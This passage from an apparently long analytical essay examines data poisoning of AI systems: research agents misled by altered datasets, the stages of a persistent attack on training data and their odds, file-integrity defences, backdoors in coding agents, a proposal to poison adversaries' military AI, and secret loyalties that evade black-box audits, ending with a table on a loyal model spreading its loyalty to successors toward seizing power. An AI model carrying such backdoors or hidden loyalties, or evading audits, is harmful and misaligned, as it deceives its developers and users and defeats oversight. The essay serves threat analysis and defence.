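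$$3 \text{ agents} \times 5 \text{ topics} \times 2 \text{ directions} \times 3 \text{ wordings} \times 5 \text{ repetitions} = 450 \text{ runs}$$

The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84.22% of runs. They reported its false findings without any caveat in 49.56% of runs, and with caveats or partial suspicion in another 9.78%. Gemini did worst, reporting them without a caveat in 62.0% of its runs, compared with 55.3% for Claude and 31.3% for Codex. The attack worked about equally well in both directions, which suggests that an attacker could choose almost any conclusion on these topics.

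The agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6%), and in 23 of those they attributed it to an honest mistake. Sometimes they made the false data look better than its description did. One agent said that the altered dataset came from a pre-registered study, one whose methods were committed to in advance, though there was no evidence of this in the dataset. Others criticised the genuine data because they had read in the altered version's description that the original had flaws.

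More demanding requests reduced the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61.33% to 26.67%, mostly because the agents were less likely to find or use the altered data. The agents were not reliably better at recognising it.

Instructing the agents to behave like rigorous scientists still left the attacker with full success in 16.67% of runs. A further set of instructions, which told them to check who had cited each dataset, look for statistical oddities and compare it with related data, reduced this to zero in 150 runs. With zero successes in 150, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%:

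$$1-0.05^{1/150} \approx 0.02$$

An attacker who knew about these checks might also prepare data that passes them. The agents still used the altered data in 40% of these runs, but whenever its false findings reached the results, the agents gave a warning or showed some suspicion.

No one has reported a real attack of this kind. Gyevnár and colleagues kept their datasets private to avoid spreading false data, but made them appear public to the agents. Agents would have to find a real attacker's upload in the same way, and a company could pay for fake downloads and accounts to make it more prominent. This attack works through retrieval and doesn't change the agents' models.

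### Whether criminals and competitors would bother

Banerjee and Aarne don't consider criminals likely to poison advanced AI models. They argue that poisoning takes a lot of skill and earns little compared with ransomware, stealing data, or stealing the model itself. In symbols, a criminal would choose poisoning only if

$$pG - C > A$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $G$ is the gain, $C$ is the cost, and $A$ is the expected profit from the best alternative crime. For a leading commercial model, $p$ is uncertain, $C$ may be high, and $A$ is large because ransomware already works.

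Banerjee and Aarne discuss one possible exception. If investment firms relied on language models for advice, an attacker could make a model's advice too favorable to certain shares, buy them beforehand, and sell when the price rose. But the attacker would have to predict how much traders would follow the model, time the purchases well, and avoid the attention of financial regulators. The argument is sensible, but they offer no data on criminals' costs or earnings.

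Hershkovitz takes the opposite view and lists criminals who corrupt fraud detectors to hide illegal payments, or trading systems to make them misjudge risk. He also writes that criminal groups now offer "data poisoning-as-a-service", renting out access to compromised datasets and models. That would matter because customers would no longer need any skill.

There is little evidence for this service. Hershkovitz doesn't name a group that sells it, a customer or a price. His sources are academic papers on attack techniques, a blog post by the AI company Lumenova, an article on a website called AI Competence, and a post on GovLoop, a site for government employees, whose title includes the prediction that poisoning "could increase in 2025". The papers support the claim that such attacks are possible, but a prediction and two web articles are weak evidence that a criminal market exists.

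There is better evidence that criminals poison simpler systems. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse of its services, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Here $C$ is close to zero, because anyone with an email account can report a message as legitimate, and $G$ is immediate, because more spam gets through. Banerjee and Aarne's argument is about the most advanced general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to a filter that directly limits criminals' income and learns from what they send it.

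A bank's fraud detector could be a similar target, since criminals' own payments may end up in its training data. But criminals can also look for payments the detector already misses. This is called evasion, and it doesn't require waiting for the bank to retrain the detector. Poisoning would be more attractive to a group that expected to defraud the same bank for years.

Hershkovitz is more cautious about corporate rivals, writing only that some firms "may attempt" to damage a competitor's models. Again, the sources are mainly technical papers and Lumenova's blog. The closest thing to a real case is disputed. In 2015 Reuters reported that two former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab claimed it had secretly sent doctored versions of harmless files to VirusTotal so that rivals' products would block the genuine files. Kaspersky denied this. It had openly run a related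 experiment in 2010, falsely labelling ten harmless files as malicious, and as many as 14 other companies followed its verdicts. Even if the secret campaign never happened, the experiment showed that one company could cheaply mislead its competitors' products.

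## What a persistent attacker must do: copy the target, poison the data, break in and replace the files

Spammers can get data into Gmail's spam filter because it learns from whatever users report. An air force's aircraft classifier, however, probably learns from private pictures on a closed network. To make it mistake one type of fighter for an airliner, an intelligence service would have to copy the classifier well enough to experiment on the copy, create poisoned data that causes this mistake in the copy, break into the developer's network, and replace the real training files without anyone noticing.

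There seems to be no public case of an attacker completing all four stages against an AI developer, but the stages have been carried out separately. Researchers have tested copying the target and poisoning the data in laboratories, and spies have broken in and replaced files at ordinary software companies.

### Copying the target

Poison acts through training, so the only reliable way to test a poisoned picture is to train a model on it. The attacker can't train the air force's classifier, and waiting for the developer to do it would take a long time. Instead, the attacker trains an imitation, called a surrogate model, and hopes that poison that works on the surrogate will also work on the original, which researchers call transfer.

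How closely the surrogate can match the target depends on what the attacker knows. Full knowledge ("white-box") covers the target's design, its parameters and how its developers train it. An attacker with partial knowledge ("grey-box") might know the design but not the parameters. An attacker with no knowledge ("black-box") has to guess from similar systems. These categories are rough. Even an attacker with "no knowledge" knows what the system is for and may learn more from job advertisements or research papers.

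A surrogate that gives the same answers as the target may not be good enough. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers to many queries. This could produce a classifier that sorts aircraft just as the original does today, but the attacker needs to predict how the next version will learn. That depends on the training pictures, how the developers clean them, and the training method. Two models can agree on almost every picture and still react differently to the same poison. Extraction also requires access to query the model, which is easy to get with a public chatbot and presumably very hard with a military classifier.

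An attack can fail far more often if the attacker guesses wrong about the victim's model or training. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) re-ran four well-known attacks on image classifiers, with 100 trials of each. Under conditions close to the original papers', the attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time. The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When the victim randomly flipped and cropped the training pictures, as is routine, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. A third attack's rate fell from 69% to as low as 18% when the victim used a more common model design.

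These attacks were fragile partly because they relied on small pixel changes tuned on a particular model. An attacker who expected flips and crops could include them in the rehearsal. The results therefore show how much a mismatch between the rehearsal and the real training can weaken an attack, but they don't set a limit on what a careful attacker could achieve. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that success could depend strongly on the size of the dataset even when the poisoned share stayed the same, so a rehearsal on a small dataset can mislead.

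Other methods transfer better. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping and colleagues used surrogate models to make poisoned pictures. The attack could still succeed against a classifier trained by Google's commercial AutoML service, whose design they couldn't see.

Backdoors in language models seem to transfer even more easily, probably because many of them don't depend on fine tuning of this kind. Almost any language model can learn to link a trigger to a response from documents that repeatedly pair the two. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents worked on models of every size they tested. The security company AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes the same backdoor in five models.

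The software around the model also matters. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two models with public parameters and tested them with three coding agent programs, which carry out a model's commands on a computer. They could make a backdoor work across different programs or tie it to a single one. An attacker who doesn't know which program the victim uses would want the first kind, while one who does know might prefer the second because fewer other people would set it off.

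An operation at RAND's level 4 has a budget of up to $10 million, which wouldn't pay for training a full-size surrogate of a leading commercial model. The attacker would have to rehearse on a smaller model or a public one, and the effect of poison can change with model size. An attacker who rehearsed on a small model would have badly underestimated Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which worked far more often in larger models, and overestimated the company bias that Graf and colleagues studied, which faded more in larger ones. An aircraft classifier is much smaller, so computing would cost little, and the main difficulty would be finding similar pictures.

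Copying can also fail without the attacker realising it. If the surrogate differs from the target in an important way, the attack may succeed in every test on the surrogate and still do nothing to the target.

### Building the poison

An attacker who only wants to make the classifier worse can scramble a large number of labels, and hardly needs a surrogate. A hidden, precise effect requires more design because the poisoned data has to do several things at once. Syros and colleagues measure two of them, the attack success rate (ASR) and the false-trigger rate (FTR):

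$$\text{ASR} = \Pr(\text{attacker's action} \mid \text{trigger present})$$

$$\text{FTR} = \Pr(\text{attacker's action} \mid \text{trigger absent})$$

The attacker wants the first to be close to 1 and the second close to 0, while the model stays as good as before at its normal work.

A backdoor in a popular product must have an extremely low false-trigger rate. If a coding agent received ten million requests a day and the backdoor activated by accident on 0.01% of them, the agent would issue 1,000 unexplained malicious commands a day, and somebody would probably investigate. A classifier that processes a few hundred aircraft a day could have the same rate and go for weeks without a visible mistake.

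The classifier also has to recognise the emblem on the fighter's tail in rain, from an angle and when something partly covers it, but mustn't react to an airline logo that looks a bit like it. The attacker needs examples of all these cases and has to retrain the surrogate to check each change.

According to AISLE, a trigger based on a property of the input, such as its topic, date or author, is harder to train than a fixed phrase. It is also more useful to an attacker who can't get a chosen phrase into the model's input, since the right topic may come up on its own.

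Supplying enough poisoned examples may be the easy part. AISLE cites a 2025 experiment in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 were enough to plant a backdoor in a code-writing model. For an attacker who can reach the training files, most of the work is therefore deciding what the examples should contain and testing them.

Attackers must also trade strength for stealth. Schwarzschild and colleagues noticed that some supposedly inconspicuous poison was easy to see, including a picture of a cat distorted beyond recognition. When they limited how much the attacks could change each picture, every attack became less effective.

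When Syros and colleagues planted a backdoor in coding agents, the models became worse at programming, which might have put off anyone who tested them. A further round of training recovered most or all of the lost performance and left the backdoor in place. The attack then succeeded up to 96.2% of the time, and some backdoored models scored higher than the clean originals on standard tests. The researchers conclude that coding agents take more work to backdoor than chat models.

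Those researchers controlled the entire training process. An attacker who only replaces files in someone else's storage can't choose the training method or add another round at the end, so 96.2% is probably an overestimate for a file swap. But developers already do a lot of training to improve performance, and might repair the damage for the attacker without knowing it.

### Breaking in

An intruder who can edit a developer's files can be far more certain that poisoned text will be used in training than someone who plants it on the public web, because the intruder can choose a file already listed for the next training run. The developer might still change the mixture of data or cancel the model.

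Private access also lets the intruder reach post-training data, which has fewer other examples to dilute the poison and is followed by less training that could weaken it. The intruder can see how the developers clean and test their data, and use that to build a much better surrogate.

In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of the backdoored coding model, the Chinese operatives trick employees of an AI company into giving up their passwords, but use the access only to study how the company filters its data. They then plant poison that can pass those filters in public code repositories. This leaves no altered file to find in the company's storage, but the operatives are less certain of success than if they had altered the files directly.

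Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States write that conventional hacking of an AI system is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the research literature. But they assume the hacker already has access, and getting it may be the hardest part.

An attacker can break in through the software that developers install. In late 2022, Smith and Ingram recount, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models. Some computers installed it in place of the real component, and it sent user names and private files to the attacker. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two malicious releases of a Microsoft toolkit for AI agents. The releases stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for services that developers use to assemble software.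 An intruder with such credentials can look like an employee or a routine automated process.

An attack of this kind can be brief. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the code editor Cursor's marketplace, according to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Anthropic's own channels were unaffected. These incidents show that AI developers depend on software that outsiders have tampered with, but none is known to have involved training data. The "poisoned" in Kovacs's title refers to ordinary malicious code.

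The intrusion at Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, went further. Lohn describes how attackers broke in and altered the code of the company's security products. They added a secret password that looked like the notes programmers leave in code for testing, and nobody noticed it for two years. They also changed how the software produced one of the random numbers used in encryption, which let them read protected traffic. All of Juniper's customers were vulnerable because they trusted the company and installed what it sent. Lohn reports that the attacks have been attributed to China.

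The Juniper attack is a good precedent for the patience and subtlety that swapping files would require, but altered code is more reliable than poisoned data. Once the password was in Juniper's product, it worked every time. An attacker who changes training files has to wait for training to finish and hope the model learned the intended behaviour.

The attacker's main risk at this stage is detection. Training and testing a large model can take months, much longer than the median time that intruders went unnoticed in Mandiant's figures. The intruder doesn't have to stay in the network once the file is in place. But if the developer discovers the break-in before releasing the model, it has good reason to check every file the intruder could have touched.

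### Replacing the files

The closest precedent for a file swap is the attack on SolarWinds, whose software many companies and government agencies used to manage their networks. In 2019 Russian hackers broke into the company and made harmless changes to its product, apparently to test whether they could. In 2020 they made malicious changes. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped to investigate, found a program that waited for SolarWinds to assemble an update, replaced one source file during the process, and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the altered update as genuine, and about 18,000 customers received it.

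Someone who replaces training files would face a similar set of checks. The simplest is a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The developer records a checksum for each file when approving it and calculates it again before training. If anyone has changed even one label in the meantime, the two checksums won't match. A checksum of the finished model can't reveal that the training files were swapped.

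An intruder who can edit both the files and the list of checksums can update the list to match the altered files. Digital signatures make this tampering detectable. The person who approves the dataset signs the list with a secret key, preferably kept on a separate device, and anyone can verify the signature. The intruder can still replace the files and the list but can't produce a valid signature for the new version.

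A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that it was clean at the time. SolarWinds's customers, for example, installed signed updates that already contained malicious code. Developers should therefore sign data as early as possible and verify it immediately before training.

This is harder with training data than with a software update, because each processing step creates new files that the old signatures don't cover. Developers filter the data, remove duplicates, mix several sources and convert the text to tokens. They would not notice files being swapped between two steps unless each step verified its inputs and signed its outputs. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of which data a developer used and where it came from. Signed files would make such records much harder to forge.

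Access logs record who opened or changed a file. Banerjee and Aarne want them to be tamper-proof, since an intruder with administrator powers could otherwise erase the evidence. Logs don't prevent changes, and a change made from an engineer's stolen account may look like normal work. They are probably most useful after an attack, when the developer needs to know which models were trained on the altered file.

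Write-once storage prevents the change itself, because nobody, including administrators, can alter or delete a saved file before a set date. The intruder might instead add a second version and change the training settings to use it, so those settings need protection too.

Under two-person approval, a change to the data or the settings takes effect only after a second employee confirms it. If an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling each person's account, and the two chances are independent, the chance of controlling both is

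$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

The real figure is likely to be higher, because the same fake email may fool both people, and busy colleagues may approve requests without looking. The second person can't read a million training examples, but they can ask why a dataset finished last month needs to change. This makes two-person approval especially useful against an insider, who has a genuine account and may have a genuine key.

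All these measures slow down researchers who want to try new data every day. A developer could reduce the inconvenience by exempting small experiments and applying the strict rules only to data for models that the public or the government will use.

After a successful swap, the backdoor must also survive any later training, and additional training on clean data often fails to remove it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried several kinds of safety training on backdoored models and none removed the behaviour. Hu and colleagues' backdoor also survived post-training on clean data. Retraining from scratch with clean files does work, because the new model is never exposed to the poison, but the developer must suspect a problem and have a clean copy, which write-once storage can provide. A developer who suspects nothing may reuse the altered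 file and poison the next model too.

An intruder with this much access might find it easier to tamper with the finished model. In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, but found that advanced AI agents could detect such edits.

### The chance that every stage works

Even a capable attacker can easily fail at one of the stages. The chances in this table are invented to show how the risks combine, and each applies only if the earlier stages have succeeded.

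| Stage | What counts as success | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The surrogate reacts to poison much as the target would | 50% |
| Building | The poison has the intended effect and stays hidden | 40% |
| Breaking in | The attacker can change the training files | 60% |
| Replacing | The developer trains on the new files without noticing | 70% |

The chance that the whole attack works is the product:

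$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.084$$

None of the stages is hopeless, but the attack as a whole has only an 8.4% chance. Now suppose that an employee tells the attacker exactly how the company cleans its data and trains its models, and that this raises the chance of building effective poison to 90%:

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.189$$

The total more than doubles, to 18.9%. If the employee instead raised the chance of breaking in to 90%, the total would be only 12.6%, because breaking in was already more likely to work. In practice the same person could probably help with several stages, so the example may understate how much an insider improves the attacker's chances.

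Persistence helps at some stages more than others. If the building stage fails, the attacker can see that on the surrogate and try again in private. With three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success at this stage rises from 40% to 78.4%, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises to about 16.5%. Copying is harder to retry, because the attacker may not know that the surrogate was wrong. Each attempt to break in or replace files gives the developer another opportunity to notice.

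This gives defenders a reason to concentrate on protecting their own storage. If signatures and two-person approval cut the chance of an unnoticed replacement from 70% to 7%, the total in the original example falls from 8.4% to 0.84%. The same tenfold reduction applies however good the attacker's laboratory is.

The calculation leaves out at least two things. A backdoor is useless unless its trigger later reaches the model, so the calculation would also need to multiply by the probability of that happening. The calculation also covers only one route, and an attacker who can't replace the files may find another way to get poison into the training data.

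### Datasets and models from outside

Developers import a lot of their material, and some of it may be poisoned. In November 2026, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft described how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. A developer who trains on a poisoned dataset teaches the model the hidden behaviour, while a developer who builds on a poisoned checkpoint starts from a model the attacker has already trained that way. In either case the attacker doesn't need to break into the developer's network, because the developer brings the files in.

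*Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with the Microsoft post, examines the second route in more detail. It describes a hypothetical attacker who releases a model to the public with an attractive claim about what it can do. People have limited ways to check the model, since no established procedure can certify that it has no backdoor. If it also scores better than the original on standard tests, they have a reason to use it.

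Smith and Ingram recommend that organisations verify checksums or signatures on imported models, use reputable sources, and test models in isolation first. Verification can detect changes made to a model after its release, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, because the malicious file will match the publisher's own checksum or signature. Testing in isolation helps against obvious malware, such as the more than 100 models found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that could run harmful code when opened. A backdoor that the model learned in training is harder to find this way.

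This route takes fewer resources than a break-in, but the attacker can't choose who downloads the model. It is therefore better suited to a criminal who would accept any victim than to a service targeting one particular air force. A persistent attacker could improve the odds by finding out which outside datasets and models the target relies on and trying to corrupt one.

### Whether AI agents bring these stages within reach of weaker attackers

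In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral's draft report says the material they reached included salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for security flaws.

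Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said the agents never got to model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was, and Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not disclosing all its testing.

The 12-hour figure may not include everything Cathedral tried. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports Anthropic's claim that the startup first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up. If so, the agents broke into only the less protected systems, and training files are more likely to be among the better protected ones.

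Chowdhary's account of Anthropic's statement doesn't mention training data, and the affected systems were for sales, personnel and IT, so there is no sign that the agents reached any. There is also no sign that they could change files, which a file swap requires. Cathedral got partway through breaking in, one of the four stages. Still, internal messages and personnel records could help an attacker decide which employee to deceive or recruit.

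Tangermann quotes an unnamed US official who worried that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could carry out the intrusion, China might not be far behind. That description is misleading if it suggests a low-level attacker, because Cathedral had raised $160 million and had contracts with at least three federal agencies. The intrusion is good evidence that AI agents can save skilled, well-funded people a lot of time, but weak evidence about what an amateur could do with the same tools.

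Capable attackers are also using AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool to attack roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which its own models hacked real organisations during tests. So AI agents can carry out parts of a break-in, which will help states as well as newcomers.

The other stages may become easier too. Attackers can download strong models to use as surrogates, and they can use language models to write large numbers of poisoned examples. Syros and colleagues expect complicated backdoors to become easier to build as coding agents and public models improve. It is less clear whether AI helps an intruder replace files unnoticed, because a valid signature requires a secret key and two-person approval requires a second person. Defenders can also use AI to watch for unusual changes.

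A small improvement at every stage adds up quickly, but weak attackers start from a very low base. Suppose that a small group has a 10% chance at each of the four stages, and that AI doubles all of them:

$$0.1^4 = 0.0001 \qquad\qquad 0.2^4 = 0.0016$$

The group's chance of success is now 16 times higher, but still only 0.16%, or about one in 625. If a criminal syndicate started at 30% for each stage, its chance would rise from 0.8% to 13%, which is more than the intelligence service's original 8.4%. On these assumptions, AI makes the biggest practical difference to organised groups just below the level of a state. However fast they hacked, they would still have to wait for the developer to train and release the next model before they could use it.

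## What persistent attackers would gain: sabotage, hidden control and secret loyalty

An organisation that puts years and millions of dollars into poisoning an AI system presumably wants something valuable. The simplest goal is to make a rival's AI worse. A more ambitious attacker might want a weapon to fail only when it detects a certain mark, or a coding model to write security flaws into another country's software. The most ambitious goal is an advanced AI system that secretly works for the attacker all the time. More ambitious goals require more from the poisoned model, and there is less evidence that anyone could achieve them.

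### Slowing a rival's AI programme

States have secretly sabotaged each other's technology before. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. In 2017 investigators found malware called Triton in the emergency shutdown system of a Saudi petrochemical plant.

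Banerjee and Aarne cite both cases as precedents for sabotaging AI, but the less famous program Fast16 is a closer match. SecurityWeek reports that the security company SentinelOne traced Fast16 to an attack in 2005 and found signs that the United States may have developed it. According to Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026), the program was almost certainly the work of a state and was used against Iran. It silently altered the results of precise calculations and physical simulations. Engineers who trust a false simulation may spend months on a bad design and blame themselves when it fails. A state that poisoned a rival's AI models would hope the rival's engineers reacted the same way.

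A state that fears losing a race has the strongest motive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would threaten to disrupt a rival's project to build AI far more capable than people. The methods range from covertly degrading training runs to physically damaging the infrastructure. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could keep the peace.

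Critics doubt that the arrangement would be stable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states can't observe each other's progress as reliably as the theory requires. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI projects would need security good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but poor enough for rival states to get in. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the right stabilising measures could make it work.

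Whoever is right, poisoning is a poor way to carry out such a threat. A state that sees its rival close to success has to act quickly, and poisoning is slow. Secret poisoning also doesn't deter anyone. It would be more useful to a state that only wanted to gain time.

An attacker that sabotages a rival's model might not gain much. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each one performs. If they notice the damage, they can go back to the last good copy and lose only the work since then and the time they spend investigating. If the damage is too small to notice, the rival hasn't lost much. The attacker does best with moderate damage, because nobody knows exactly how good a new model ought to be, and developers might mistake the loss of quality for a research idea that didn't work.

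Banerjee and Aarne considered state sabotage of AI models unlikely when they wrote, because the United States and China were not in an urgent race and AI was not yet essential to developing weapons. They expect this to change, and it may already be changing. By their figures, the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. These figures measure planned spending rather than the harm a faulty model would do, but a state has more reason to sabotage a technology that its rival's military depends on.

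### Failure on a chosen mark

A general who discovers that the army's drones are unreliable can ground them, so an attacker would gain more from drones that pass every test and then ignore any vehicle with a certain mark. The mark would play the same role as the emblem on the fighter jet's tail, but in a machine that decides what to shoot at.

The model doesn't need to be intelligent, since even an ordinary image classifier can learn a backdoor. The hard part is choosing a mark that the attacker's own forces can carry and that never appears in the rival's tests.

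A military could probably use such a backdoor only once. After a few drones had flown past marked vehicles, their operators would compare the footage and start using the mark to identify vehicles to attack, so most of the benefit would come in the first days of a war. The attacker also couldn't test the mark on the rival's drones beforehand, so a commander would have to risk soldiers' lives on a mark that had worked only on a surrogate model, and the rival might have retrained its drones in the meantime.

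### The proposal to use poisoning as a covert weapon

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should poison the military AI of countries such as China and Russia. The Lieber Institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point, published the piece as his personal view. Poisoned drones might misidentify American vehicles, and poisoned reconnaissance systems might misread terrain. Conti argues that poisoning these systems would cost the United States relatively little, while its adversaries would have to spend heavily on finding and repairing the damage.

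Conti bases his legal argument on Title 50 of the United States Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government acknowledging its role. The president must approve each operation in a formal finding and notify Congress. Conti argues that poisoning a foreign military's data fits this definition, and that the armed forces could support an intelligence agency's operation, as they did in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. He also describes poisoning as a modern form of "preparation of the environment", the military term for secret work that makes a later operation easier.

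The law of armed conflict generally doesn't apply in peacetime, but Conti recommends following three of its principles anyway:

- **Distinction:** poison only military systems, such as those used for targeting.
- **Proportionality:** design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, so that civilians don't suffer excessive harm.
- **Necessity:** expect a concrete military advantage.

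The argument from Title 50 is plausible, but it covers only American law. Governments disagree about whether a secret peacetime operation inside another country's computers violates that country's sovereignty. The safeguards may also be weaker than they seem. Title 50 exempts "traditional military activities" from its definition of covert action, and in 2018 Congress declared that clandestine military cyber operations can count as such activities. If the armed forces ran the operation themselves, they might not need a presidential finding.

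Conti acknowledges several practical risks. Adversaries could retaliate in kind, and the United States is particularly exposed because its military relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. Adversaries are also developing defences. If a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States. Poisoning could also erode trust in AI around the world. Conti concludes that protecting American service members justifies these risks if the operations have proper legal and ethical oversight.

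The risk to civilians deserves more weight. Conti accepts that an adversary may keep using a damaged system, and a targeting system that is worse at recognising military vehicles may be worse at telling them from buses. A narrow backdoor that makes a drone hold fire would be much safer than corrupting the system generally, but harder to build.

Two of the benefits Conti expects are also in tension. He wants backdoors that stay hidden for years, and he wants adversaries to lose confidence in their AI and return to slower human decisions. But an adversary who has lost confidence in a drone will stop using it or inspect it, and the hidden backdoor will then be of little use. The United States could pursue either aim, but would struggle to achieve both against the same system.

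Conti thinks that an AI engineer working for the adversary would be the most reliable way to deliver the poison, though also the riskiest. He sees opportunities to recruit one, noting that China produces more AI talent than any other country and that more than 90% of Chinese students who take AI doctorates in the United States stay there. But graduates who stay in America aren't working in Chinese military laboratories, so the 90% figure is evidence that recruitment would be harder.

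### Flaws in one country's software

Intelligence services spend a great deal of money finding flaws in other countries' software, and many of those flaws become useless when someone fixes them. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of the backdoored coding model, set in 2028, AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies, and a handful of models write nearly all of it. The Chinese operatives want a more efficient method than searching for flaws, and by poisoning one of these models they can weaken software across the whole economy.

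The poisoned model adds subtle flaws to American projects, such as an error in how a program checks who is logging in. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the affected software, and Chinese intelligence uses the flaws to break into financial and military systems. The developer discovers the backdoor nine months later. By then nobody can tell which code is safe, so companies and agencies have to rewrite years of work.

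This attack requires more of the model than the drone attack does. The model has to infer whom it is working for and write flaws that pass review, but few enough that its work looks like ordinary AI-generated code, which also contains mistakes. Even a small increase in flaws can be valuable to the attacker. Suppose 2% of the model's code changes would contain an exploitable flaw anyway, and the backdoor raises this to 2.5% for American customers. In ten million changes for those customers, 50,000 more would contain an exploitable flaw.

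A developer who suspected this could give the model the same tasks with and without signs of an American customer, and compare the results. With flaw rates of $p_1 = 0.02$ and $p_2 = 0.025$, the number of tasks needed in each group is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 13{,}800$$

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible for a large company, provided it has a reliable way to find the flaws and thinks of comparing customers by country. A test of overall code quality would probably miss the problem.

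The scenario is less convincing about what happens after the flaws are in place. Most of the affected code would be private, so the operatives would still have to work out which systems contained a usable flaw and how to reach it. Criminals, other governments and defenders could find the same flaws, and defenders would be especially likely to if they had a different company's model review the code. A flaw in an American product might also end up on Chinese computers. The attack could still be very valuable to an intelligence service that wanted to get into many systems and didn't mind which ones, but it would be much less reliable for entering a particular system on a particular day.

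### How a loyalty differs from a backdoor

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a coding model decides in advance what the model will do and when. With a secret loyalty, the attacker decides only whom the model should serve, and the model determines what to do and when. For example, a loyal model might write a flaw into one customer's code, give another customer a slanted briefing, and behave normally for a third because someone is checking its work. An aircraft classifier with a backdoor can't really have a loyalty, because it only chooses labels.

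Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), call the person or organisation that benefits from a secret loyalty the "principal". As Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains, they place loyalties on two scales. One measures how many situations activate the loyalty, from a single trigger to anything the model judges to be an opportunity, and the other measures how freely the model chooses its actions. A simple backdoor is at the low end of both scales, and there are intermediate cases between it and the broadest loyalties.

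Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built examples near the narrow end. They trained three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour a particular politician. If a user's extreme views could benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. The models did this in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

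The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty by questioning the models in five ways, without looking at their parameters. None of the methods worked unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best one succeeded only 17% of the time. Screening the training data with another language model was more promising. It flagged some of the poisoned conversations, though the samples were very small.

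Teaching the loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations, while teaching a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response, took fewer than 1,000. The more poison an attacker needs, the more chances the developer has to find some of it.

Larger models might need less data. Their training already covers who the world's leaders are and what those leaders want, so an attacker wouldn't have to add that. But the attacker would still have to train the model to pursue a president's goals in every situation, and that may be what takes so much data. Lamerton and Roger found that the loyalty was about equally strong at all three model sizes, but their results don't settle the question because they didn't measure how few examples each size needed.

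Their models also had no long-term plan. They gave harmful advice under certain conditions, but didn't wait years for the right moment to act. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time weren't capable enough to scheme in that way, but might be in the near future. They added that the attack method may not need to change, because poisoned data that gives one model a simple bias might turn a more capable one into a schemer.

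### Why AI research could make a loyalty catastrophic

Tom Davidson describes three attacks in a rough research note, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). Two use a password, a trigger that the attacker or an accomplice enters deliberately.

| Attack | Effect on the model | How it could end in a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty without a password | Pursues a hidden goal all the time | The model makes sure its successors have the same loyalty, until all the company's most advanced systems share it |
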